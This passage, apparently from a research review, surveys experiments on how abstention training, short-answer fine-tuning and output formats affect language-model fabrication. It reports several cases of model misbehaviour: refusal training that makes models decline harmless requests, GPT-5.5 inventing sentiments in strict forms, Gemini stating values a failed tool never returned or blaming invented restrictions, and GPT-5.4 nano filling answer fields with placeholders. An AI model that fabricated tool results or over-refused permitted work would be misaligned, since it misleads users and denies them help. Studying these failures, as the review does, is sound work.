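Here m is the number of tokens in the answer and tᵢ is the i-th token. For the other questions, the target remains the model's own answer. The researchers also trained a version in which an answer key determined which questions to abstain on, as in R-Tuning.

They tested the models on 700 short questions about people, places and things that did not appear in training. The first four columns of figures are error rates per attempt, and the last is the error rate for confidence-based abstention multiplied by its coverage.

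| Model | Original | Control trained on own answers | Abstention from an answer key | Abstention from confidence | Coverage | Errors per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7% | 74.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 55.3% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.5% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% | 2% |
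| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 66.1% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.9% | 58.0% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% | 3% |

In all six models, both kinds of abstention training cut the error rate per attempt far below the control's. But Qwen3 4B answered only 9% of the questions after training, so it correctly answered about 7% of the total, down from roughly a third before.

In another control, the researchers gave extra weight to the uncertain questions but kept their answers as targets. The resulting model answered nearly everything and made errors at about the original rate, so extra practice on those questions cannot explain the improvement, though this check used only 250 questions. All of the tests used short questions from the same two collections as the training data, so they show that abstention transfers to new subjects but do not test whether it transfers to new kinds of task. The method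 also cannot correct a confident error, because it uses the model's confident wrong answers as training targets.

### Invented terms and longer answers

Uluoglakci and Temizel's *HypoTermInstruct* has the largest set of paired runs and tests for an effect on longer answers. They built a dataset of 11,151 questions about invented terms, which they checked do not exist, with 31,487 responses that acknowledge uncertainty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B under 100 configurations each. For every configuration, they also trained a control in which ordinary instruction examples replaced the ones about invented terms, for 400 runs in total.

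The median changes on three tests were:

| Test | Change relative to the paired controls |
|---|---|
| Questions about invented terms | +1.36% to +26.46% |
| FactScore, the share of supported claims in biographies | +0.52% to +0.61% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | −0.31% to −0.26% |

The biography result is evidence against the claim, because writing about a real person is a different task from recognising an invented term. If learning to admit ignorance in one task made models invent details in the other, the share of supported claims should have fallen, but it rose slightly. The rise is too small to be much of a benefit, and it could have happened because the models said less about obscure people, so it doesn't prove that they became better at judging individual facts.

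The MMLU score fell by about 3 questions in 1,000, which could reflect a little forgetting or a few more abstentions. Even if every one of those questions became a new false answer, the effect would be small compared with the changes other researchers have found when training models on unfamiliar facts. Another advantage of training on invented terms is that no model can know a fact about them, so abstaining is always correct and the conflicts that Zhu and colleagues describe should be rarer.

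### Abstaining on part of an answer

*Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes Seal, a method that lets a model abstain on single tokens instead of whole questions. Seal adds a rejection token to the vocabulary. When the next word in a training target doesn't fit the model's existing knowledge, the model can assign some of its probability to the rejection token instead of learning to predict the unfamiliar word confidently.

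According to *PRISM* (2026), which uses Seal as a baseline, Seal's training objective combines the usual error on the target words with a term that discourages rejection when the model could have predicted the word correctly. Seal also uses the rejection token when the model writes an answer, penalising continuations where the token's probability is high. For a little-known painter, the penalty might steer the model away from "was born on 3 July 1871" and towards "was a landscape painter".

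Huang and colleagues report less hallucination with Seal on six datasets of short and long answers, across three models of different sizes, with little loss in the ability to follow instructions. This is evidence that a model trained with an option to abstain can also give more accurate long answers. The result does not isolate the effect of training, because Seal also changes how the model chooses its words after training. In its own comparison with Seal, *PRISM* kept the penalty but left out beam search, which explores several continuations at once, so that a stronger search would not give Seal an advantage.

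### A comparison that favours the claim

One experiment with a control did find more wrong answers after researchers added abstentions. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied models that answer questions with the help of retrieved documents. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions from each of two datasets, Musique and HotPotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several documents. They trained three versions for each dataset:

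- The control kept all 2,000 true answers.
- The random version replaced 400 answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know".
- The targeted version replaced 400 answers to questions whose documents did not contain enough information.

They tested each version on 500 new questions from the same dataset.

| Training | Musique: abstained | Musique: errors per question / per attempt | HotPotQA: abstained | HotPotQA: errors per question / per attempt |
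|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 59.4% / 67.3% | 9.2% | 44.2% / 48.7% |
| True answers only | 0% | 68.6% / 68.6% | 0% | 56.6% / 56.6% |
| Random abstentions | 1.2% | 75.8% / 76.7% | 0.8% | 57.6% / 58.1% |
| Targeted abstentions | 2.2% | 74.8% / 76.5% | 2.0% | 56.8% / 58.0% |

On Musique, the versions trained to abstain gave 31 to 36 more wrong answers out of 500 than the control. On HotPotQA, the difference was between one and five answers, which is too small to support a conclusion.

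The Musique result is the most direct support for the claim in these experiments, but there are reasons to doubt that abstention targets caused it. Joren and colleagues say that training was not smooth and that versions saved at different points gave very different results. They kept whichever version had the most right answers. The models trained to abstain also had 400 fewer answered examples, so they may have learned the task less well. A control with 1,600 true answers and no abstentions would have tested that. The test questions came from the same dataset as the training examples, so even a reliable effect would not show that fabrication increases elsewhere.

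Another reason for doubt is that the models in the retrieval experiment barely learned to abstain, which is the behaviour that is supposed to have caused the harm. They abstained on only about 1% or 2% of questions, although 20% of the targets were abstentions. Kang and colleagues' model at least learned from its scattered labels how often to abstain.

Before fine-tuning, the model abstained on 11.8% of Musique questions, and training on true answers alone reduced this to zero. Wrong answers rose from 59.4% in the original model to 75.8% in the random-abstention version, but more than half of that rise also appeared in the control trained only on true answers. Comparing the random-abstention version only with the original model would therefore overstate the effect of the "I don't know" targets. On HotPotQA, nearly all of the rise also appeared in the control. These results suggest that the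 answered examples in an abstention dataset can teach a model to stop abstaining, as the imitation argument predicts, and that a small share of abstentions may not offset them.

An and colleagues got a very different result with retrieved text. They trained a model on TriviaQA with the R-Tuning recipe and tested it on questions that came with a document containing the answer. The training reduced wrong answers from 28.8% to 11.8% of all questions, and from 28.8% to 16.2% of the questions the model attempted. When the researchers added documents that were relevant but did not contain the answer, the training reduced wrong answers from 36.2% to 15.3% of all questions, and to 23.3% of those attempted. Right answers also fell, by 10 percentage points in the first test and 13 in the second.

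This experiment had no control trained only on answers, but it did test the model on a new task. The model had learned to abstain when it could not answer from memory, and then had to abstain when it could not find the answer in a document. An and colleagues labelled a question "I don't know" when the model got it wrong, whereas Joren and colleagues, in the retrieval experiment, chose which questions to label that way either at random or by whether the documents were sufficient. A model can sometimes answer from memory even when the documents are insufficient, so choosing by sufficiency would still have trained the model to abstain on some questions it could answer.

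### Safety refusals

Research on safety refusals usually measures outcomes other than fabrication. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied how the target answers refused the harmful requests. Some targets contained only a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that", some only the reason for refusing, and others both.

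After training on a refusal followed by a reason, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only about 40% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. Training on reasons alone raised this to between 60% and 71%, depending on the test. The models still complied with only 2% to 6% of harmful requests. Training on stock refusals thus seems to make models react to alarming words, so they refuse safe requests much as a model with false abstention declines questions it could answer.

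Kim and Kim measured accuracy on MMLU, which is the closest they came to counting false answers to factual questions. Llama scored 52.3% after training on refusals with reasons and 46.5% after training on reasons alone, while Mistral 7B did better with reasons alone (50.9%) than with refusals and reasons (46.6%). All of these models had learned to refuse harmful requests, so comparing them tests the wording of the target responses and cannot show whether safety training itself makes a model less accurate. A direct test would train a second model on the same ordinary instructions, but replace the harmful requests with 256 harmless ones and normal answers, and then compare how often the two models state falsehoods.

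## Experiments that train models on short answers

A model trained on short answers also gives much shorter replies to requests unlike its training questions, and it often stops following instructions or showing its reasoning. It is less clear whether such training also increases fabrication, because most of these experiments did not count false statements and the few that did had conflicting results.

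### How far brevity spreads

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3, Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini) on 9,600 questions with answers of about 30 tokens. They did this separately for engineering and recent biomedical research, which gave six fine-tuned models. They then ran general tests unrelated to either subject.

| Test | Median words per reply, before → after | Average change in score |
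|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 190 → 20 | −44.9 points |
| Maths problems (MATH-500) | 242 → 42 | −28.0 points |
| Reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 122 → 54 | −36.0 points |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | 46 → 23 | −30.5 points |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | No written reply | −0.4 points |

One prompt was to write an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote. Before training, SmolLM3 wrote 155 words. After training, it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election", which is not a letter and begins with a capital.

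On MMLU, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, so the model didn't write any replies. The steady score suggests that training mainly changed how the model replied and left most of its knowledge intact. But this test can't detect fabrication in written replies.

Most of the score lost on the reasoning test came from replies in which the scoring program could find no answer. Across the six settings, the original models gave 1,154 right answers, 370 wrong ones and 96 unreadable replies. After training, the counts were 571, 328 and 721. Wrong answers fell from 23% to 20% of all questions, but rose from 24% to 36% of replies with a readable answer. These wrong answers were mistakes in reasoning rather than invented facts.

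Preference training can shorten replies too. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), direct preference optimisation with short preferred answers shifted output length towards 15 words, and three related methods shifted it towards 2. Models also copy long answers, as in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), where a model imitated the length and tone of the long reasoning monologues in its training data.

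### Short replies and failed tasks

Shi and colleagues also used other training methods, and fine-tuned 60 models in total. Models that kept more of their original reply length also tended to keep more of their score, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 on three tests. The next table gives the fine-tuned models' failure rates on questions that the original model got right.

| Reply length relative to the original model's | Instructions | Maths | Reasoning |
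|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 70% | 84% | 83% |
| 25–50% | 46% | 60% | 58% |
| 50–80% | 29% | 34% | 35% |
| 80–125% | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Over 125% | 49% | 37% | 46% |

Replies that had grown longer also failed more often, so failure was associated with any large change from the original reply. Missed word counts don't explain the drop in instruction-following either. After standard fine-tuning, the pass rate fell by 11 points on length requirements, but by at least 55 points on requirements such as using a given format or opening phrase. These figures pool different training methods and don't prove that shortening caused the failures. For example, a model that has stopped working through maths problems will both write less and get more of them wrong.

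### Keeping the original replies

The remedy, InstructReplay, starts by having the original model answer 9,600 general instructions once. Fine-tuning then mixes these saved replies with the short answers in equal numbers and minimises:

loss = error on the short answers + 0.25 × difference from the original model on its saved replies

The second term penalises changes in the model's predictions, like the penalty in Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation. The researchers changed what they trained the model on alongside the short answers to find out which part of the method mattered.

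| Added to the training | IFEval reply length, relative to original | Average decline on the five tests | Gain on questions about the new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% | 28.1 points | 15.2 points |
| Original model's predictions on the short answers | 19% | 20.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Its predictions on text it wrote without a prompt | 62% | 9.2 points | 15.6 points |
| Ready-made answers to general instructions | 74% | 7.5 points | 15.7 points |
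| Its own answers to those instructions, as ordinary targets | 82% | 3.1 points | 15.0 points |
| Its own answers, matching all its predictions (InstructReplay) | 85% | 2.4 points | 15.5 points |

All six versions learned a similar amount from the same short answers, so neither the new facts nor the short targets made the damage unavoidable. Protecting the models' behaviour on the short answers did little, because the damage was to their replies to general instructions. With the ready-made answers, the models' maths solutions kept their original length but the score still fell by 4.3 points, so preserving length was not enough to prevent losses.

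The experiment doesn't separate the effect of brevity from that of new facts, because no two models were trained on the same facts with answers that differed only in length. The closest comparison used Self-Rewrite, a method in which the original model first rewrote the training answers in its own words, at an average of 40 to 142 tokens depending on the setting. Models trained on the rewrites kept 53% of their reply length on instructions, and their scores fell by 11.5 points on average instead of 28.1. But the rewrites were also closer to the model's usual style, and the models learned slightly less from them. Kaplan and colleagues' known-facts control used short training answers without new facts, but its test answers were also short.

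Shi and colleagues came closest to measuring fabrication when they checked answers about the newly taught facts. Three other models judged whether each answer stated the central fact and whether it added claims that the source did not support.

| Training | Engineering: correct answers with an unsupported addition | Biomedicine: correct answers with an unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 of 121 (68%) | 106 of 235 (45%) |
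| Short answers | 66 of 254 (26%) | 35 of 570 (6%) |
| Self-Rewrite | 149 of 246 (61%) | 94 of 501 (19%) |

Training on short answers made such additions less common, probably because a one-sentence answer has little room for them. Some of the additions may have been true, since the judges checked them only against the source material. The result also covers only the subjects and kind of question the training targeted, so it doesn't show what the same models would invent in a biography.

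### Short answers from a prompt or from training

Developers can also get short answers without changing the model's parameters by putting examples in the prompt. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this with fine-tuning in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*. They fine-tuned three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on 2,500 questions from each of three datasets, then tested them on other questions from the same dataset. For one model, Llama 3.2 3B, they also tried putting five or ten short example answers in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

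Fine-tuning almost eliminated abstention, probably because every training target was an answer. On Natural Questions, the original models declined to answer between 3.8% and 5.9% of the questions, while the fine-tuned models declined at most 0.4%. The published counts don't include the model prompted with short examples, so they don't show whether the examples alone would have had the same effect.

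A model that abstains less doesn't necessarily make more errors overall. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 0.4 to 3.1 points, apparently counting only attempted questions. Suppose the original model abstained on 6 of 100 questions and got half of the other 94 wrong, making 47 errors. If the trained model answered all 100, it would make about 50 errors with a 0.4-point rise in accuracy, or about 47 with a 3.1-point rise. The error rate per attempt would fall in both cases.

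Hu and colleagues also tested whether outside software could still detect the errors. They sampled ten answers to each question and used three methods to compute an uncertainty score from how much the answers disagreed. The table gives the average probability that a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only small added components.

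| Dataset | Original Llama | Short examples in the prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.727 | 0.709 | 0.743 | 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.833 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| SQuAD (answer in a supplied passage) | 0.701 | 0.747 | 0.773 | 0.765 |

Training made errors easier to detect on all three datasets, while prompting helped only on SQuAD. The researchers connect this to how uniform the answers were. On Natural Questions, the examples in the prompt increased the spread of answer lengths (the standard deviation rose from 5.0 to 9.0), whereas LoRA and two similar methods reduced it. When all ten answers have the same form, any remaining differences are more likely to be in content. Short-answer training can therefore remove "I don't know" from a model's replies while making its uncertainty easier to measure by repeated sampling, which doesn't help someone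 who reads only one answer.

### Task data and everyday chat

An older experiment did count false statements in free-form replies. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of the first LLaMA model, with 7 billion parameters, each on 40,000 examples from one of three sources. FLAN is a collection of conventional language tasks, many with very short answers. ShareGPT contains everyday conversations with ChatGPT, and Self-Instruct contains instructions and answers written by a language model. GPT-4 then extracted the factual claims from each model's replies to 1,000 questions in five fields and judged whether they were true.

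| Training data | Replies with at least one false claim | False claims as a share of each reply |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN (tasks) | 64.1% | 28.7% |
| Self-Instruct (synthetic) | 63.0% | 27.7% |
| ShareGPT (chat) | 61.1% | 22.9% |

These are averages over the five fields, but the task-trained model did worse than the chat-trained one in every field on both measures. Li and colleagues suggest that task data teaches the format of an answer and neglects factual knowledge.

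This fits the claim about short answers, but the datasets also differed in subject, quality and author. The researchers did not control for length, although they note that shorter replies contain fewer facts and so have fewer chances to be wrong. Adding the task data to a mixture of the other two datasets raised the share of false claims by about 1 to 2 percentage points in four fields and lowered it by almost 3 in biomedicine. This effect is much weaker than the comparison of separate datasets suggests.

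### Concise models and unanswerable questions

More recent experiments trained models to reason or reply more briefly, then tested whether they recognise questions they can't answer. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models passages that did not contain the answer to the question and counted how often each model said so. A model that answers anyway is usually fabricating. The table shows several of their comparisons. L1 and Thinkless use reinforcement learning to control how much a model reasons, and O1-Pruner trains a model to cut unnecessary steps. The preference training used pairs in which the preferred reply was both shorter and better.

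| Starting model | Training | Average tokens on this test | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | L1 | 1,125 → 395 | 51.0% → 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Thinkless | 487 → 691 | 53.2% → 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | L1 | 373 → 362 | 60.2% → 56.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Preference for shorter replies | 373 → 231 | 60.2% → 63.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | L1 | 523 → 373 | 75.8% → 79.0% |
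| Qwen3 8B | Preference for shorter replies | 523 → 452 | 75.8% → 75.0% |
| QwQ 32B | O1-Pruner | 497 → 383 | 67.4% → 73.0% |

The two smallest models became much more likely to answer unanswerable questions. The larger ones changed little or improved, even when their output shrank by a quarter or more. Thinkless made the output longer on this test, so short output can't explain that model's decline. Just asking the original models to be concise changed their scores by at most 2.4 points.

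Zeng and colleagues compared each model with itself before training, not with a model trained the same way but without pressure to be brief. If all the training problems had answers, reinforcement learning could have taught the small models always to give one, however long their reasoning was. Most of these methods shorten the reasoning before an answer, so they differ from training on short answers.

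As a check on their warmth experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same training conversations to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned two models on them. The fine-tuned models' error rates on factual, medical and misinformation questions ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. This is some evidence that training on concise replies isn't generally harmful, although the rewriting changed tone as well as length.

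A drop in accuracy after short-answer training would not prove that brevity was the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning can also lower scores. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* fine-tuned three models on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations with unaltered replies. Scores fell by 2 to 14 points on TriviaQA and by 3 to 9 on TruthfulQA.

### Testing long answers directly

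None of these experiments trains one model on short answers and another on long answers to the same questions, then compares the false claims in their long replies. Such a test would show whether training on short answers teaches a model to leave out caveats, partial answers and corrections.

Suppose a training dataset includes the question "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" A full answer can explain that she won only two, in 1903 and 1911. If every target in the dataset is a single year, the target for this question may be "1911", which accepts the false premise. Similarly, an uncertain answer such as "probably the early 1870s" might become "1872". After thousands of such examples, a model could learn to give one definite answer to any question, even when it has room to say more.

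Short answers can still include abstentions ("Not known") and corrections ("she won two"), though, so brevity and missing caveats are separate features of the data. A direct test would therefore need four models, trained on short or long answers, with or without abstentions and corrections. The training data should use only facts that the original model already gets right.

The test replies would also have to be the same length. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that longer responses had a smaller share of correct claims, mainly because models run out of facts they know reliably. Suppose the short-trained model writes a biography with 5 claims, 1 of them false, and the long-trained model writes one with 20 claims, 6 of them false. The first has the lower error rate (20% against 30%), but it may only have stopped before reaching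 the obscure details. If both models wrote 20 claims and the short-trained one made more errors only when its training data lacked abstentions and corrections, their absence would be the more likely cause. If it made more errors with or without them, that would point to brevity itself.

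## Experiments that change only the requested answer format

A developer can ask the same model the same question twice and change only the kind of reply requested. The model's parameters, and therefore its knowledge, are the same both times, so any consistent difference comes from the request, and there is no need to find a separate matched control. Such tests measure how a form or a word limit affects a reply. Measuring the effect of training on forms or short answers would require running the same test before and after that training, which none of the following studies did.

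### One question in three formats

Usman's PhantomFill, from July 2026, is the most direct test of whether forms lead to fabrication. Usman asked thirteen models how people were reacting to 40 posts that showed the numbers of likes and replies but no reply text, and requested the answer in three formats:

- In prose, the model writes two to four sentences and can simply say that it has no replies to go on.
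- In the form with an escape value, it can enter "insufficient_evidence" as the sentiment and leave the lists and text fields empty.
- In the strict form, it must choose a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative reaction.

The table gives the share of replies that described a reaction the model had not seen.

| Model | Prose | Form with an escape value | Strict form |
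|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 fabricated once in 40 prose answers, never when it had an escape value, and every time in the strict form. In one answer it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. It almost always declined in the other two formats, so a failure to notice that the replies were missing can't explain the change.

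However, the 100% score is partly a result of the test's design, because any model that completes the strict form has to pick a sentiment, and every available sentiment counts as a fabrication. The score therefore shows that GPT-5.5 always filled in the form instead of breaking its rules, but not how many false claims it would add if the format let it avoid them.

### Labels and quotes

A second set of items gives some evidence on that question. Usman wrote 20 customer-support tickets with details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but with a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. The strict form asked for the customer's mood, the main complaints and a representative quote. GPT-5.5 invented a mood in all 20 cases, for example by inferring from a high priority and three earlier contacts that the customer was "frustrated". It invented complaints in 3 cases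 and a quote in none, writing instead that no quote was available. (The paper's abstract describes the model as quoting customers it never heard, but the field-by-field counts contradict this.)

The gap between moods and quotes is probably mostly due to the fact that a model can write a disclaimer in a text field but not in a fixed list that lacks an option such as "unknown". However, with only 20 tickets, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

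The answerable versions of the tickets included the transcript. GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly on all 20 of these, so they were not simply guessing or refusing out of habit.

Two other studies found similar behaviour with different tasks. *VisionTrap* (2025) asked models unanswerable questions about images, with or without a list of possible answers. In one category, removing the list raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 57% to 89%. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on requests to use software tools, such as a restaurant search that needs a location and a radius. When the user left out a required detail, the models tended to invent it instead of holding back the tool call. These omissions lowered accuracy more than any other change to the input. The test had no prose version, so it doesn't show how much the format contributes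 to this behaviour.

### How general the effect is

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, but GPT-5.5 is the only one of the thirteen models that went from almost no fabrication to constant fabrication. The nine open models already invented a reaction in 65% to 100% of their prose replies, with an average of 91%, so the strict form could raise that average by at most 9 points. Gemma 4 e4B had the lowest rate in prose and rose from 65% to 100%. For most of the others, the main problem was that they took the number of likes as evidence of what people thought, whatever the format.

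The Claude models don't fit the general claim either. Haiku invented a reaction in 55% of its prose replies but in none of the strict forms, because it refused to complete them and explained why in prose. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet fabricated slightly less in the forms than in prose. On the support tickets, none of the three fabricated in any format, and Opus returned a small data record of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". A program expecting a completed form would fail on Haiku's prose, but a developer could easily write software to recognise records like Opus's.

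The samples are small, with 40 trials in most cells of the table, 20 per format for the tickets, and 10 per model in a test of added instructions. In that test, Usman told six models not to infer sentiment. In the strict form, the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5, while Phi-4 went from always fabricating to leaving every field empty. Usman ran GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their developers' coding tools, which may add their own instructions. Usman argues that hidden instructions would make the measured effect smaller, but instructions that stress following a format could make it larger.

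Usman's explanation is that training makes following a schema a hard rule and abstaining a preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. Usman inferred this from finished models, without training any. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus differ in much more than their training on forms.

There is some indirect evidence that training affects how models respond to particular formats. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) gave models requests such as "Name a tree" and asked for the answer either as a single word or inside a short piece of JSON, a common machine-readable format. The models' answers became more alike with JSON and XML, but not with YAML and CSV, which are also data formats. The paper's favoured explanation is training for tool use. Because any tree is a correct answer, this result concerns the variety of answers and not fabrication.

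### Forms that exclude the honest answer

Asking for a form leaves a model free to refuse, as Haiku did. Developers can prevent this with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would break the format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out when this can make an answer worse. If the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same, the probability of the right answer y becomes:

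P(y with blocking) = P(y without blocking) / Z

Z is the product of the total probabilities of the tokens that the format allows at each step of the right answer. Z is never more than 1, so blocking the other tokens cannot make the right answer less likely, provided the format allows that answer.

A strict form breaks that condition when the question is unanswerable. Suppose a model gives "insufficient evidence" a probability of 90%, "mixed" 6%, "positive" 3% and "negative" 1%. If the form doesn't allow "insufficient evidence", the software removes it and scales up the rest, so "mixed" gets 60%, "positive" 30% and "negative" 10%. The model now fabricates a sentiment every time, although it strongly favoured the honest answer.

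Adding an escape value restores the condition, but it helps only if the model gives that value a reasonable probability. Usman ran five open models with constrained decoding and an escape value. In about 200 trials, they used it 12 times for the level of controversy and never for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Usman interprets this as the models refusing to abstain where it matters. A simpler explanation is that the same models had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose replies, so there was little reason to expect them to mark the evidence as insufficient in a form.

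A required field can even reduce fabrication if one of its values means failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as an account balance with a tool that always failed. When the tool reported an error, every reply disclosed it. When the tool reported success but returned a redacted value, 45% of replies were dishonest, meaning that they stated a value the tool had not supplied or blamed an invented restriction.

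Across 688 questions and eight kinds of failure, 14.1% of replies were dishonest. The rate fell to 0.9% when the researchers added one sentence requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, with 92 replies improving and one getting worse. The status line gives the model an explicit way to report failure before it commits to a value.

Escape values can also cause false abstention. In one study, adding an "Unknown" option lowered accuracy on true-or-false questions by 19.8 points. Developers therefore need to test a form on answerable questions too, as Usman did.

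### Accuracy lost to structured output

Forms can make answers worse even when they allow the right one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, define the "format tax" as a model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it has to use a given format. They tested ten models on maths, science and logic problems in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The formats included a section for reasoning before the answer, so the models did not have to answer at once. For the six open models, the averages were:

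| Reply | Accuracy | Replies in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss came from requesting the format, and enforcing it added less than two points to the loss. Nguyen and colleagues also attribute most of the loss to differences in prompts and formats. When they kept both the same, enforcement matched or improved accuracy. For example, it raised the smallest Qwen3 model's score from 60.7% to 66.1% on a task of joining the last letters of names. Part of the disagreement over enforcement comes from scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if their software can't extract it, so enforcement raises scores when it makes answers readable. Lee and colleagues try to recover answers from badly formatted replies.

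The open models gave wrong answers in the required format to about a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly in free-form replies. Average accuracy fell by only 4 to 6 points, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right. The share of right answers that became wrong was lowest when the two replies were similar in length and exceeded 40% when the formatted reply was much shorter or much longer. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern after fine-tuning.

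Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by separating reasoning from formatting. In one version, the model answered freely, then converted its answer to the required format. Compared with a single formatted reply, this raised accuracy by 6.8 points on average, with significant gains in 42 of 72 comparisons and significant losses in 2. In the other version, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The average gain was larger, at 9.2 points, but accuracy fell significantly in 11 comparisons.

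These problems all had answers, so the format tax measures lost competence, not a greater tendency to invent answers. Answering in prose first might also reduce fabrication, but it couldn't fix PhantomFill's strict form, because a model that correctly wrote that it had seen no replies would still have to choose "positive", "negative" or "mixed".

Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it. If this is because the models' developers trained them on structured output, such training can make models better at answering in a requested format. The researchers say they cannot tell whether this is the reason.

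Any such training may also be narrow. Enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's maths score by 59 points, but enforcing JSON did not lower it. Under XML, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems.

### Requests for brevity

Most of the evidence that asking for brevity increases false statements comes from Le Jeune and colleagues. They collected satirical articles and misleading forum posts in English, French and Spanish and turned them into serious-sounding questions. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the election. One model answered Italy and described a confidential agreement between the Italian and French leaders.

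Each model answered about 430 of these prompts with neutral instructions or none, and about 446 with an instruction to be brief, such as "answer the question in a few words". Three of the 17 models tested also judged the replies, by majority vote. Instructions to be brief significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large, by up to 20%. They had no significant effect on the other six, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

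*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that models asked to be concise lack the space to point out a false premise, explain the error and give the right information. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the judges also accepted a reply that said only that the event never happened or that the model knew nothing about it, and either takes only a few words. A request for a short answer may also imply that the question has a short answer, which would make a correction less likely even where it would fit.

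The test also covers only a narrow kind of falsehood. When a question was reasonable and only the published answer was satirical, a model passed if it did not repeat the satire, even if its own answer was wrong. The results therefore show that instructions to answer briefly make many models more likely to accept a false story, but not that they increase errors on factual questions in general. Training on short answers could have the same effect if it makes a model brief everywhere, but the researchers tested only instructions.

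The next version of the benchmark added reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) reports that none of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but no better at handling questions that contained a false premise. The announcement gives no new comparison of brief and neutral instructions, so the brevity result is still based on models released by early 2025.

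### When shorter answers are more accurate

For questions with true premises, the evidence mostly favours short answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models on 3,000 facts across 600 topics. Each model answered every question once on its own, in a single sentence, and once as part of a longer request for five facts on the same topic. Almost all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately.

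In the longer replies, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. It was 57% after four correct answers and 24% after three wrong ones. The researchers conclude that errors lead to further errors. But a run of correct answers also suggests that the model knows the topic well, which would produce the same pattern even if no answer affected the next.

Zhao and colleagues tested that possibility with GPT-4o. They changed the first sentence of its biographies to include errors, such as a wrong birth date, and let the model continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate either way, with 91.2% of claims correct after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one. GPT-4o is stronger than the models in the five-fact test, so this result doesn't rule out a cascade of errors in smaller models.

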